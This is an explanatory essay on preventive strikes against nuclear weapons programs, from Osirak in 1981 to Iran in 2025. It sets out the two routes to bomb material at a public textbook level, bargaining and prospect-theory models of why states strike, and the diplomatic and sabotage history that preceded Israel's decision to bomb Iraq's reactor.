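# Preventive Strikes on Nuclear Weapons Programs, from Osirak in 1981 to Iran in 2025

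## What a preventive strike is and how a state gets the bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in southeastern Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria. On 13 June 2025 Israel opened an air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined it.

These were preventive strikes, which are attacks meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Israel has a standing policy of making them, known as the Begin doctrine after Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Days after the 1981 raid, he announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, traces the 2007 and 2025 attacks to the same doctrine and thinks Iran was a much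 harder target than Iraq or Syria, mostly because of what Iran was building and where.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks by what the attacker hopes to gain. A preemptive attacker sees an advantage in landing the first blow rather than receiving it, while a preventive attacker expects a fight now to go better than a fight in some later year. The study's model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, arguably the only clear-cut preemptive war in a century. The study calls the Osirak raid a "classic preventive attack".

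In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. Leaders who preempt do not want a war but think one is coming anyway, while those who attack preventively choose war now because they fear a worse one later. The ones who attack preventively care less about the current dispute than about the shift in power.

The two kinds of attacker therefore need different evidence. A government considering preemption can count the enemy's existing forces, but it is hard to tell whether the enemy has decided to use them. A government considering prevention has to forecast forces that do not exist yet. Since there is no attack plan to discover, it usually infers the rival's intentions from general beliefs about the regime. RAND adds that when nuclear weapons are involved, leaders may find the mere possibility of an attack intolerable, even if they don't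 think one is likely.

The distinction between preemption and prevention matters in law. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law has long been looser, the lawyer Michael Karnavas explains in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*. It allows a state to act against a threat so imminent and overwhelming that it leaves "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", a standard that dates from the Caroline incident of 1837. In RAND's view, true preemption meets this standard but prevention usually does not. Governments therefore have a reason to call any strike preemptive. The Bush administration used the word in 2002 for attacks on threats that had not fully formed, and the Israeli military used it in June 2025.

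Lawyers disagree about that last case. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars* treats the Israeli and American attacks as part of a general erosion of the rules. A contributor to the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog applied a more permissive test, which allows a state to strike if its enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attack and there will be no later chance to stop it. The contributor found no public evidence that either condition was met. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy forum, think the strikes make more sense as a new phase of an armed conflict already under way. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends the strikes as both a response to Iranian attacks since April 2024 and anticipatory self-defense.

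The legal category does not predict the political reaction very well. The 1981 raid on Osirak and the later raid in Syria were both surprise attacks on a reactor, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the first, while the second drew less formal censure, as The Jewish Independent notes.

Explaining a preemptive strike means looking for evidence that leaders believed warnings of an attack, while explaining a preventive strike means looking at their forecasts. Osirak shows how the two categories can blur. RAND points out that Israeli leaders faced a distant threat that they thought they could remove only by acting at once. Nobody claimed that Iraq was about to attack, and the urgency came from the condition of the reactor.

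### Two routes to a weapon

Getting the explosive material is the hardest stage of building a bomb, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. A state can get bomb material by raising the share of uranium-235 or by turning uranium-238 into plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough that the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

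On the plutonium route, a reactor bombards uranium-238 with neutrons. An atom that absorbs one becomes uranium-239, which decays over hours and days into plutonium-239. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a rule of thumb of one gram a day per megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time yields about 10 kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs. (Osirak was rated at 40 megawatts, but its fuel was highly enriched uranium with little uranium-238, so the rule does not apply directly.) The plutonium leaves the reactor in intensely radioactive spent fuel. Workers have to separate it chemically in a second plant, using shielding and remote-handling equipment, in a step called reprocessing.

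On the uranium route, a state enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Molecules containing the slightly heavier uranium-238 drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. The enriched gas moves on to the next machine, and the depleted gas goes back to the previous one. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect the machines in cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent uranium-235. At 20 percent, uranium is classed as "highly enriched", and a bomb is possible in theory but would be impractically heavy. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, which takes some 40 to 90 stages.

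Experts differ on whether reprocessing or enrichment is the easier route. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a reactor with reprocessing might require less advanced technology than many enrichment methods. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, calls reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the 1993 comparison covered a range of enrichment methods, several of them very difficult, and the office already expected states seeking the bomb to turn to centrifuges, since designs were circulating and the plants were easy to hide.

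### Why 60 percent is nearly 90 percent

The percentages mislead. Sixty looks like two thirds of the way to ninety, but almost all the work is over by then.

The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) explains enrichment by counting atoms. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent. Removing 105 more raises the share to 20 percent, and removing another 27 leaves seven in eight, close to 90 percent. By the same count, the share reaches 60 percent after about 23 of those 27 are removed, so going from 60 to 90 percent means removing roughly four more atoms after the first 988.

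This ignores the uranium-235 left in the waste. When that is counted, each kilogram of product needs (*x*p − *x*t)/(*x*f − *x*t) kilograms of feed, where *x*f, *x*p and *x*t are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste. The enrichment effort, in separative work units (SWU), is the mass of product times V(*x*p), plus the mass of waste times V(*x*t), minus the mass of feed times V(*x*f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

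Holdren calculates what it takes to produce one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent. Starting from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent left in the waste, it takes 232 kilograms of feed and 202 SWU. Starting from 60 percent material, it takes 1.55 kilograms and 5.3 SWU. By his figures, 97 percent of the enrichment work is already done when uranium reaches 60 percent. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts the share at 99 percent. He estimates that Iran had used 55,330 SWU to produce its 60 percent stock by June 2025 and needed only 564 more to bring it to 90 percent. The two results can be reconciled because Holdren enriches to 93 percent and leaves almost no uranium-235 in the waste, whereas Goldston's total fits a faster run that stops at 90 percent and leaves the waste at about 20 percent.

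Goldston calculates that one cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges, with a capacity of 912 SWU a year, could turn uranium enriched to 60 percent into fuel for a bomb every 25 days. The same cascade would need more than five years if it started with natural uranium.

After enriching uranium, a state must still convert the gas to metal and build the device. Holdren reports estimates of a month to a year for fabrication. He notes that uranium enriched to 60 percent would explode without further enrichment, though substituting it for the same mass of weapons-grade uranium in a simple design would cut the yield to about a quarter.

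### What there is to bomb

A reactor is a large building that cannot move, and outsiders can detect its construction and operation. It also takes years to replace. Iraq bought Osirak from France in 1976 and had not started it by June 1981, when a single raid destroyed five years of construction. A reprocessing plant is useless without a reactor to supply it with spent fuel.

Centrifuges offer no comparable target because they are small, and a state that can build one hall of them can build another and put both under a mountain. According to Berenji, Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria because its sites were fortified, deep underground and far apart, and because bombing would not remove its expertise.

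A stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent holds nearly all the separative work that went into it, in a few hundred kilograms of material that workers can seal in canisters and drive away. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, such a stock lets a secret enrichment site be smaller and easier to hide. By Holdren's numbers, one percent of Iran's 20,000 to 22,000 pre-strike centrifuges would supply 1,000 to 2,000 separative work units a year, enough to finish enriching the uranium for several bombs. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of the centrifuges could therefore still fail if the canisters survived.

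### How a window closes

A closing window is the period before a strike becomes much less effective or much more dangerous. The window can close in different ways, including when a state fuels a reactor, when it buries a plant, or when outsiders lose track of its nuclear material.

Once a reactor runs, radioactive fission products build up in its core, and bombing it may scatter them over people nearby. Israel argued that it had to hit Osirak before the reactor reached criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, because destroying it afterward could cause a meltdown. Aircraft could still have hit the building a year later, but the strike would have done more harm to civilians in Baghdad and to Israel's standing. The approximate date of fueling is also known in advance, so a cabinet can plan around it.

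Burying a facility makes a strike less effective, because below a certain depth an attacker's bombs can't reach the machines inside. That depth depends on the attacker's bombs, so one country can lose its chance to strike effectively while a better-armed ally still has one.

Losing track of material is the hardest of these to plan around because it can't be tied to a date. The IAEA lost the ability to verify Iran's centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, and Goldston considers it credible that Iran has since hidden a cascade or more. A government in that position cannot tell whether its chance to strike is about to end or ended some time ago. This uncertainty is a reason to strike soon, before more disappears, but it is about as strong a reason to expect that a strike will miss the most important targets.

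Even when a window is open, a strike may not be worth the risk. Levy points out that the benefit may be too brief if the target can rebuild within a few years. Leaders also act on their beliefs about the window, which can be wrong. RAND gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders thought that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to beat. This belief helped push them into war, even though they overestimated how fast Russia was growing.

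### Explaining a strike

Explaining a decision means saying what the leaders believed and wanted at the time, what else they could have done, and why they chose as they did. Whether the decision was legal, whether it was moral, and how it turned out are separate questions.

Writing about the 1981 Osirak raid often confuses whether it was wise with why Begin ordered it. Patrick Sullivan, who directs West Point's Modern War Institute, calls the raid a success by Israel's stated justification, since the reactor was gone, but arguably a strategic failure, since Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger weapons effort. The evidence for that response became available after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. It matters a great deal in judging whether the raid was wise, but it cannot help explain Begin's decision because he did not have it.

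Levy also objects to the term "preventive war" because it labels an event by its supposed cause. He can think of no war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and he would rather treat it as one motive whose weight the historian has to establish in each case. Likewise, calling the Osirak raid preventive describes its aim but does not explain why Israel bombed when it did. Fear of a rising rival is not the whole answer, since the United States watched the Soviet Union and then China build the bomb and attacked neither.

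One possible explanation for the rest is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Another is prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take larger risks to avoid a loss. A leader who says that time is running out fits either explanation, so that statement alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

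## Two theories of why states strike before a rival arms

Declining-power theory holds that states attack because they expect a fight now to go better than facing a stronger rival later. This is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the two sides fail to reach a settlement. War destroys things that both value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, even when one of them is growing stronger.

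Prospect theory is about individuals rather than states, and it starts from experiments on how they choose between gambles.

### A deal the rising state cannot keep

In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon attributed the failure to reach a settlement to the commitment problem. In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something they both want, worth 1 in each period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and rises permanently to *p*₂ in the next period. Both states value a payoff one period away at a fraction δ of its present worth, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

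If the declining state fights now, it expects (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*. If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war, which comes to *x*₂ = *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ). All the rising state can do to make waiting attractive is give up everything in the first period. The best peace on offer is therefore worth 1 + δ(1 − *x*₂)/(1 − δ), and the declining state attacks if fighting is worth more. Rearranging gives Fearon's condition for an attack:

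δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the stream of benefits is worth 10, and war lowers the declining state's payoff by 2. The rising state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war now and a 60 percent chance later. Fighting now is worth 8 − 2 = 6 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will later demand 80 percent of the benefits, so peace is worth 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

A permanent 70–30 split would give the declining state 7 and the rising state 3, which is more than either expects from a war. But once the rising state could get 80 percent, it would have no reason to settle for 30, and no court could enforce the deal. If the shift in power were small, with the rising state's chance of winning reaching only 24 percent, the best available peace would be worth 6.04 to the declining state, which would accept it rather than attack.

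Neither side in this model misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, so it doesn't need to expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States if it had dominated the oil market, even though nobody thought it would invade the United States. By the same logic, a government might bomb a rival's nuclear program without believing the rival would ever use the weapon, because a nuclear-armed rival could drive harder bargains on other issues.

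In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy gave more weight than Fearon to the danger of a later attack. He proposed that the motive for preventive war grows with how fast a state is declining, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a future war is, and how likely it is to win now with acceptable losses. Levy's version fits better when a cabinet talks mainly about its cities being destroyed, and Fearon's when it talks about losing its freedom to act.

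A nuclear program is an unusual case of decline, because the state that strikes is often much stronger than its target and will remain so by most measures. Levy suggested that a state with no fear of being overtaken may still care about a rival crossing a critical threshold, giving the example of Israel's worry about an Iraqi bomb.

The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would not need to attack now. Fearon also notes that the problem eases when states can reliably transfer the sources of military power. Enriched uranium is one such source, since a government can ship it abroad and inspectors can weigh what arrives. Shipping it out only helps if the inspectors can also rule out a hidden stock.

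### Why size and speed matter

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. To avoid war, a state that is weak now but rising has to offer its opponent at least what the opponent could get by fighting now. The rising state can hand over everything in the current period, but from later periods it can credibly promise only what remains after it takes the share that its future strength will guarantee. If the total is less than the opponent can get by fighting, the opponent fights.

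Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. For very patient states, Powell's condition is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of what they are dividing that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 percent of the value, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If the same total change were spread over enough periods, it might never exceed the threshold in any one of them, and the two sides could keep adjusting their deal.

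If fighting would destroy only 2 percent, a shift of just over 2 points is enough. This helps explain why a state might order an air raid when it would never start a full war. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a war in these models settles the dispute for good. A raid destroys less partly because it leaves the dispute unsettled, with a target that survives and can rebuild.

Powell describes another reason to attack that requires no sudden shift. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer a war that removes the threat to paying indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying able to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. He feared that this cost, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He seems to have thought that deterrence would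 work, but he questioned whether the country could afford it.

Domestic politics can create a similar problem. In another of Powell's models, a governing faction fights because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, and its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it for losing office. A strike shortly before an election could fit either this explanation or the one about a rising enemy.

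Preventive war is not the usual response to a rising rival, and Randall Schweller notes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that power shifts have only sometimes ended in war. He also claims that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, although Israel had bombed Osirak eleven years earlier. Schweller was writing about declining great powers facing challengers, and his claim can still hold if a single raid does not count as a war. Levy expected limited attacks to be more common than large preventive wars when leaders do not think a large war is inevitable, because limited attacks are less risky.

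### Strike now or wait

Bargaining models explain why a deal fails, but a cabinet considering a strike also has to decide when to act. Suppose a rival's bomb would do the state 100 units of harm and carrying out a strike would do it 10. A strike would succeed 90 percent of the time now and 30 percent of the time later, after the rival has buried its plant. Diplomacy has a probability *q* of ending the program in the meantime.

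Striking now brings a certain loss of 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing another 100, so the expected loss is 20. If the state waits and diplomacy works, it loses nothing. If diplomacy fails, it strikes at the worse odds and expects to lose 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 80, which is still less than the 100 it would lose by accepting the bomb. If *q* is the chance that diplomacy works, the expected loss from waiting is 80(1 − *q*). Striking now is better if 20 is less than 80(1 − *q*), which means *q* is below 0.75. On these numbers, a government that gave diplomacy a 70 percent chance of working would still be right to strike immediately.

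The result depends on a later strike being less likely to succeed. If a later strike would also succeed 90 percent of the time, the expected loss from waiting would be 20(1 − *q*), and any chance of diplomatic success would make waiting the better choice. If the later odds were 70 percent, the cutoff for *q* would be 0.5. The danger of the bomb is the same in each version, so it cannot by itself explain why a government strikes this year rather than next.

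Poor odds today have the opposite effect, because falling odds are a much weaker reason to strike now when striking now gains little over striking later. Suppose that a strike has only a 40 percent chance of success now and a 30 percent chance later. Striking now then has an expected loss of 70 and beats waiting only if *q* is below 0.125.

The example also assumes that a successful strike ends the threat. If success only delays the bomb and averts half of the loss of 100, the expected loss is 65 from striking now and 95 from striking later. The cutoff then falls from 0.75 to about 0.32.

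The argument so far assumes that the attacker knows the program exists. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider what happens when the attacker only suspects it. In their model the rival chooses whether to build a bomb, whereas in simpler models power shifts without anyone choosing it. If the attacker could see that choice clearly, its threat to strike would deter the rival from starting. If it can't, the rival may try to finish a bomb in secret. The attacker knows this and may strike on inconclusive evidence.

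With the numbers above, a government might need little evidence to justify a strike. Let *s* be its estimate of the chance that the program is real, and suppose that it must strike now or never, with no hope from diplomacy. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*s*, while a strike with a 90 percent chance of success has an expected loss of 10 plus 10*s*. Attacking is therefore better once *s* passes about 11 percent. If the strike has only a 30 percent chance of success, the threshold rises to about 33 percent. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not building nuclear weapons. They illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

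### Gains and losses

The calculations above use expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, also weights by probability, but it measures an outcome by its value to the person choosing rather than by its raw size. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) argued that expected-utility theory describes people's actual choices badly and offered a replacement. The reference point in that replacement is the state of affairs that a person treats as normal.

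The version of prospect theory with the most widely used numbers comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25 percent chance of $150 and a 75 percent chance of $50, next to a list of sure amounts, and the student said which amounts they preferred to the gamble. The researchers used these choices to work out the sure amount that each student considered equal to each gamble.

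The typical student treated a 75 percent chance of winning $100 as equal to a sure $52, well below its expected value of $75. A 75 percent chance of losing $100 was about as bad as a sure loss of $63, so the typical student would take that gamble over a sure loss of $70. This pattern of avoiding risk with gains and accepting it with losses is called the reflection effect, and all 25 students mostly followed it when the probability was 50 percent or more. At low probabilities the pattern reversed. Students treated a 5 percent chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $8, so they would have paid more than the expected loss of $5 to insure against it.

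Students showed loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, when gambles involved both possible gains and possible losses. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted a 50% chance of winning about $202.

Tversky and Kahneman summarized the results in two functions. The first gives the subjective value of a gain or loss of size *x*:

- for a gain, *v* = *x*^0.88
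- for a loss, *v* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity: going from a loss of 50 to a loss of 100 hurts less than losing the first 50. The coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The other function replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

Here *g* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The function gives small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. (With several possible losses or several possible gains, the theory applies the function to cumulative probabilities, but a gamble with one gain and one loss does not need that step.)

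These are medians from a small group of students choosing between sums of no more than $400. Individual answers were noisy, and when the researchers repeated a gamble in a later session, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income and still overweighted small probabilities. That experiment offered only gains, so it doesn't show how people behave when they could lose a great deal. The functions are better for showing how the theory works than for estimating what a prime minister will do.

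### The same strike from two reference points

Suppose accepting a rival's bomb means a sure loss of 50. A strike has a 40 percent chance of preventing any loss and a 60 percent chance of failing and starting a war, which would bring the total loss to 100. The expected loss is 60 from striking and 50 from accepting, so accepting has the better expected value.

Now apply the two functions, with "the rival has no bomb" as the reference point.

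- Accepting: 50^0.88 is 31.27, and multiplying by −2.25 gives −70.4.
- Striking: 100^0.88 is 57.54, and multiplying by −2.25 gives −129.5. The decision weight for a 60 percent chance of a loss is 0.518. The value of striking is 0.518 × −129.5 = −67.1.

Prospect theory therefore predicts a strike, by a small margin. This prediction depends on both diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting; with only one of them, the leader would accept the bomb. With diminishing sensitivity alone, striking would score −77.7 and accepting the bomb −70.4. With weighting alone, and no curve in the value function, the scores would be −116.6 and −112.5. Loss aversion, a common explanation for such choices, has no effect on this one, because every outcome is a loss or zero, so the coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both sides and cancels.

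Prospect theory explains a strike at somewhat unfavorable odds but not a nearly hopeless one, at least with the stakes in the strike example and Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. By their estimates, people find a sure loss of $100 as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. In the strike example, that means a leader will gamble if the chance of success is above about 36 percent, whereas a leader who maximizes expected value would need a chance above 50 percent.

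Next, suppose the leader has come to regard the rival's bomb as a fact, so the reference point is a rival that already has the bomb. The outcomes are the same as before.

- Accepting changes nothing and scores 0.
- Striking offers a 40 percent chance of getting back 50 and a 60 percent chance of losing a further 50. The decision weight for the gain is 0.370, so the gain contributes 0.370 × 31.27 = 11.6. The loss contributes 0.518 × −70.4 = −36.4. The total is about −24.9.

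Under prospect theory, accepting the rival's program is now much better than striking, because a strike risks a loss as large as the possible gain, and loss aversion gives the loss more weight. The chance of success needed to justify a strike rises to about 79 percent. Expected value still favors accepting by 10, because moving the reference point subtracts the same amount from every outcome. A leader who follows expected value therefore accepts in both cases, while one who follows prospect theory switches from striking to accepting without learning anything new about the rival or the bombers.

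### Which option is the gamble?

In that example, accepting the bomb had a certain outcome and striking had a risky one, but a cabinet could just as well see the choice the other way around. Bombing another country brings sure losses, such as condemnation and retaliation, while waiting leaves open the chance that the program stalls, the regime falls or the bomb turns out not to matter.

Suppose that striking brings a certain loss of 50, while waiting has a 40 percent chance of no loss and a 60 percent chance of a loss of 100. These are the same numbers as before, with striking and waiting swapped. Prospect theory now scores waiting at −67.1 and striking at −70.4, so it predicts that the leader will wait, even though striking has the smaller expected loss (50 against 60). A strike can also serve as insurance. If leaders see a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of 100 and can remove it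 by accepting a certain loss of 7, the students' choices suggest that they will strike, even though the expected loss from waiting is only 5.

The main objection to using prospect theory to explain preventive strikes is that, after the event, a historian can usually find a description of the choice that makes the theory fit. The underlying problem, which Levy (1997) identifies in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, is that the theory covers how people evaluate options but not how they frame them. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of framing. This hardly matters in an experiment, where the experimenter frames the choice, but ministers in a cabinet frame it themselves and may not agree on how.

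The best reply is to establish the frame from evidence that does not depend on the decision. Minutes, diaries and memoranda from before the vote may show which position leaders treated as normal and which option they regarded as certain. If these records show that leaders who struck had seen waiting as a gamble with decent odds, the theory has failed. The test is hard to carry out because the relevant papers often stay secret for decades, and participants who write memoirs already know the outcome.

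Levy also argues that expected-utility theory can accommodate much of prospect theory, because rational choice assumes little more than that leaders have consistent preferences and choose the option they most prefer. It does not require a leader to be cautious or to care about losses and gains equally. In the example with a 40 percent chance of success, a leader who did not distort probabilities would still strike if the exponent on losses were 0.7 instead of 0.88. A leader who privately put the odds at 55 percent would also strike, as would one who expected to lose office for letting the rival get the bomb and counted that as a further loss. A single strike at seemingly poor odds therefore cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

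Levy's own earlier work combined the two approaches. In 1987 he assumed, citing Kahneman and Tversky, that states give more weight to losses than to gains. He also included leaders' attitudes toward risk among the factors affecting the preventive motive. Declining-power theory can incorporate those assumptions without changing its central claim about the future balance of power.

Expected-utility theory cannot explain a choice that changes only because the problem is described differently. Tversky and Kahneman point out that rational choice requires equivalent descriptions to produce the same preferences, and experiments repeatedly find that they don't. Useful historical evidence would therefore be a case in which a leader's estimates of the odds and costs stayed about the same while the reference point, and then the decision, changed. Such cases are hard to find because whatever makes leaders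 rethink what is normal usually gives them new information too.

The two theories are even harder to tell apart when the window for a strike is closing, because both roughly predict a strike at good odds just before the deadline. In the earlier example, a strike's chance of success falls from 90 to 30 percent. Evaluating that example with Tversky and Kahneman's functions, and counting losses from a world with no bomb and no strike, moves the cutoff for diplomacy's chance of success from 75 percent to about 70 percent. No historian could tell from the records whether a cabinet had put that chance at 68 or 73 percent.

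### Where the predictions differ

Levy (2003) surveys the uses of prospect theory in political science and ends with the conceptual and methodological problems of applying it to politics. Some of these problems are less severe when the evidence covers more than one decision. Statistical studies can compare nuclear programs that were attacked with those that were not, and a detailed history of one case can trace how leaders' reference points changed.

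Recent losses are a useful test because they matter for different reasons in the two theories. Under declining-power theory, a setback matters only if it changes the forecast, the odds of success or the expected harm from a strike. Under prospect theory, a leader who has not accepted the setback still judges outcomes against the earlier position and will take risks to get back to it. The effect of a rival's slow progress in prospect theory also depends on whether leaders adjust to it. Leaders who get used to each step stop seeing the existing program as a loss and start seeing the dangers of a strike as one. If they keep the old reference point, they count each step as a further loss.

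Public speeches are poor evidence because a leader who wants support will describe any threat as a looming loss. Leaders' private statements can be more useful, but only if the historian looks past general expressions of alarm.

| | Declining-power theory | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Leaders strike shortly before an expected fall in the chance of success or a jump in the rival's power. If the expected date moves, the strike moves with it. | Leaders strike when they come to see inaction as a sure loss, which may be well after the best military moment. |
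| Response to poor odds | Poor odds count against a strike, and leaders turn to containment, deterrence or diplomacy. | Leaders who see inaction as a sure loss accept somewhat worse odds than expected value would justify. Leaders who see the strike as the sure loss prefer to wait. |
| Recent losses | They matter only if they change forecasts, capabilities or costs. | They make leaders more willing to take risks until the leaders accept the new position as normal. |
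| Adaptation to a rival's progress | Getting used to a program makes no difference. Leaders respond to the further shift they expect and to what a strike can still prevent. | Leaders who have adapted become less willing to strike. Leaders who have not adapted remain willing to gamble. |
| Private language | Leaders compare the odds now with the odds later, discuss dates, and doubt that the rival would keep a bargain once it was stronger. | Leaders talk about recovering a lost position or avoiding a certain loss, and describing the same outcomes differently changes their preference. |

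## Israel's decision to bomb Iraq's reactor, 1975 to 1981

Israel spent six years trying to stop Iraq's reactor by other means before bombing it. The case is useful for comparing the two theories because some of the evidence dates from before the raid. From July 1980, Begin talked privately about the reactor with the US ambassador, Samuel Lewis, who reported the conversations to Washington. Two days after the raid, Lewis wrote a cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), that reviewed those reports and quoted from several of them.

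Much of what Israeli officials have said about their reasons comes from later memoirs and interviews.

### The French sale

In the mid-1970s Saddam Hussein, who was not yet Iraq's president, approached the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, about buying a reactor. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), a study by a US Air Force major who interviewed Israeli policymakers, reports that Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that produces plutonium well. France could not supply one. In 1976 Iraq bought a French Osiris-type research reactor, together with a smaller reactor, training and a limited supply of fuel. The purchase opened two possible routes to a bomb. Iraq could divert the fuel, which was weapons-grade at 93 percent uranium-235, or use the reactor to make plutonium.

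Italy sold Iraq a hot cell, a shielded laboratory in which technicians can separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. Laboratories also use hot cells to prepare medical isotopes, so Ford goes too far in writing that Iraq's could have had no purpose other than separating plutonium.

Saddam told an interviewer in September 1975 that the French deal was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. In the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs and Options*, an interagency memorandum from about 1979, American analysts reported no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to build a bomb, but they believed it had decided to put itself in a position to do so.

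The IAEA was to inspect the reactor, and France took further precautions in secret, which it described to US officials, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints the US National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents. One precaution was to irradiate the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to divert. It is unclear whether France told Israel. If it did not, Israeli ministers were assessing the reactor without knowing about precautions that made it less dangerous.

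### Diplomacy and sabotage

Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, raised the sale with Chirac and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in April 1975, while French and Iraqi officials were still drafting the agreement. After Begin's Likud party replaced Labor in 1977, Israel kept trying to stop the reactor but also tried to make it less dangerous. Its ambassador in Paris asked France in July 1977, and again in January 1978, to supply a less enriched fuel called Caramel. France refused both times, saying Iraq had contracted for something else.

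Israel also sought help from other governments. In February 1977 Allon sounded out an Iranian official, who already knew about the reactor but would not help publicize it. Ford writes that the official feared drawing attention to similar plans in Iran. The Carter administration pressed France without success, and in July 1980 Carter said publicly that the United States would not impose its views on nuclear suppliers such as France.

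On 6 April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor cores being built for Iraq at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, shortly before delivery. In June 1980 Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Two months later three bombs exploded at the Italian company that was making the hot cells. The National Security Archive's introduction attributes the sabotage in France and the killing to Israel without qualification. Ford is more careful, noting that French authorities never caught the saboteurs and doubted that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed al-Meshad.

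### Iran's raid and the October vote

On 17 July 1980 Begin, who had just spent about ten days in hospital, asked Lewis to his home and spent the whole meeting on the reactor. He wanted Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was "too late". Lewis warned Washington that Israel might act within six months, possibly with an air strike. When Lewis returned on 22 August with a reassuring answer, Begin replied that Israel did not intend "to rely on promises".

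Iraq invaded Iran in September. On 29 September the US embassy reported hints that Israel was tempted to bomb the reactor under cover of the war, and the next day two Iranian F-4 jets bombed it. The raid caused only light damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*, but it frightened away the French and Italian technicians for several months, which delayed the reactor's start-up. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned its own strike, shelved it when Iran got there first, and revived it after the technicians returned in early 1981. He inferred this and did not cite any Israeli source.

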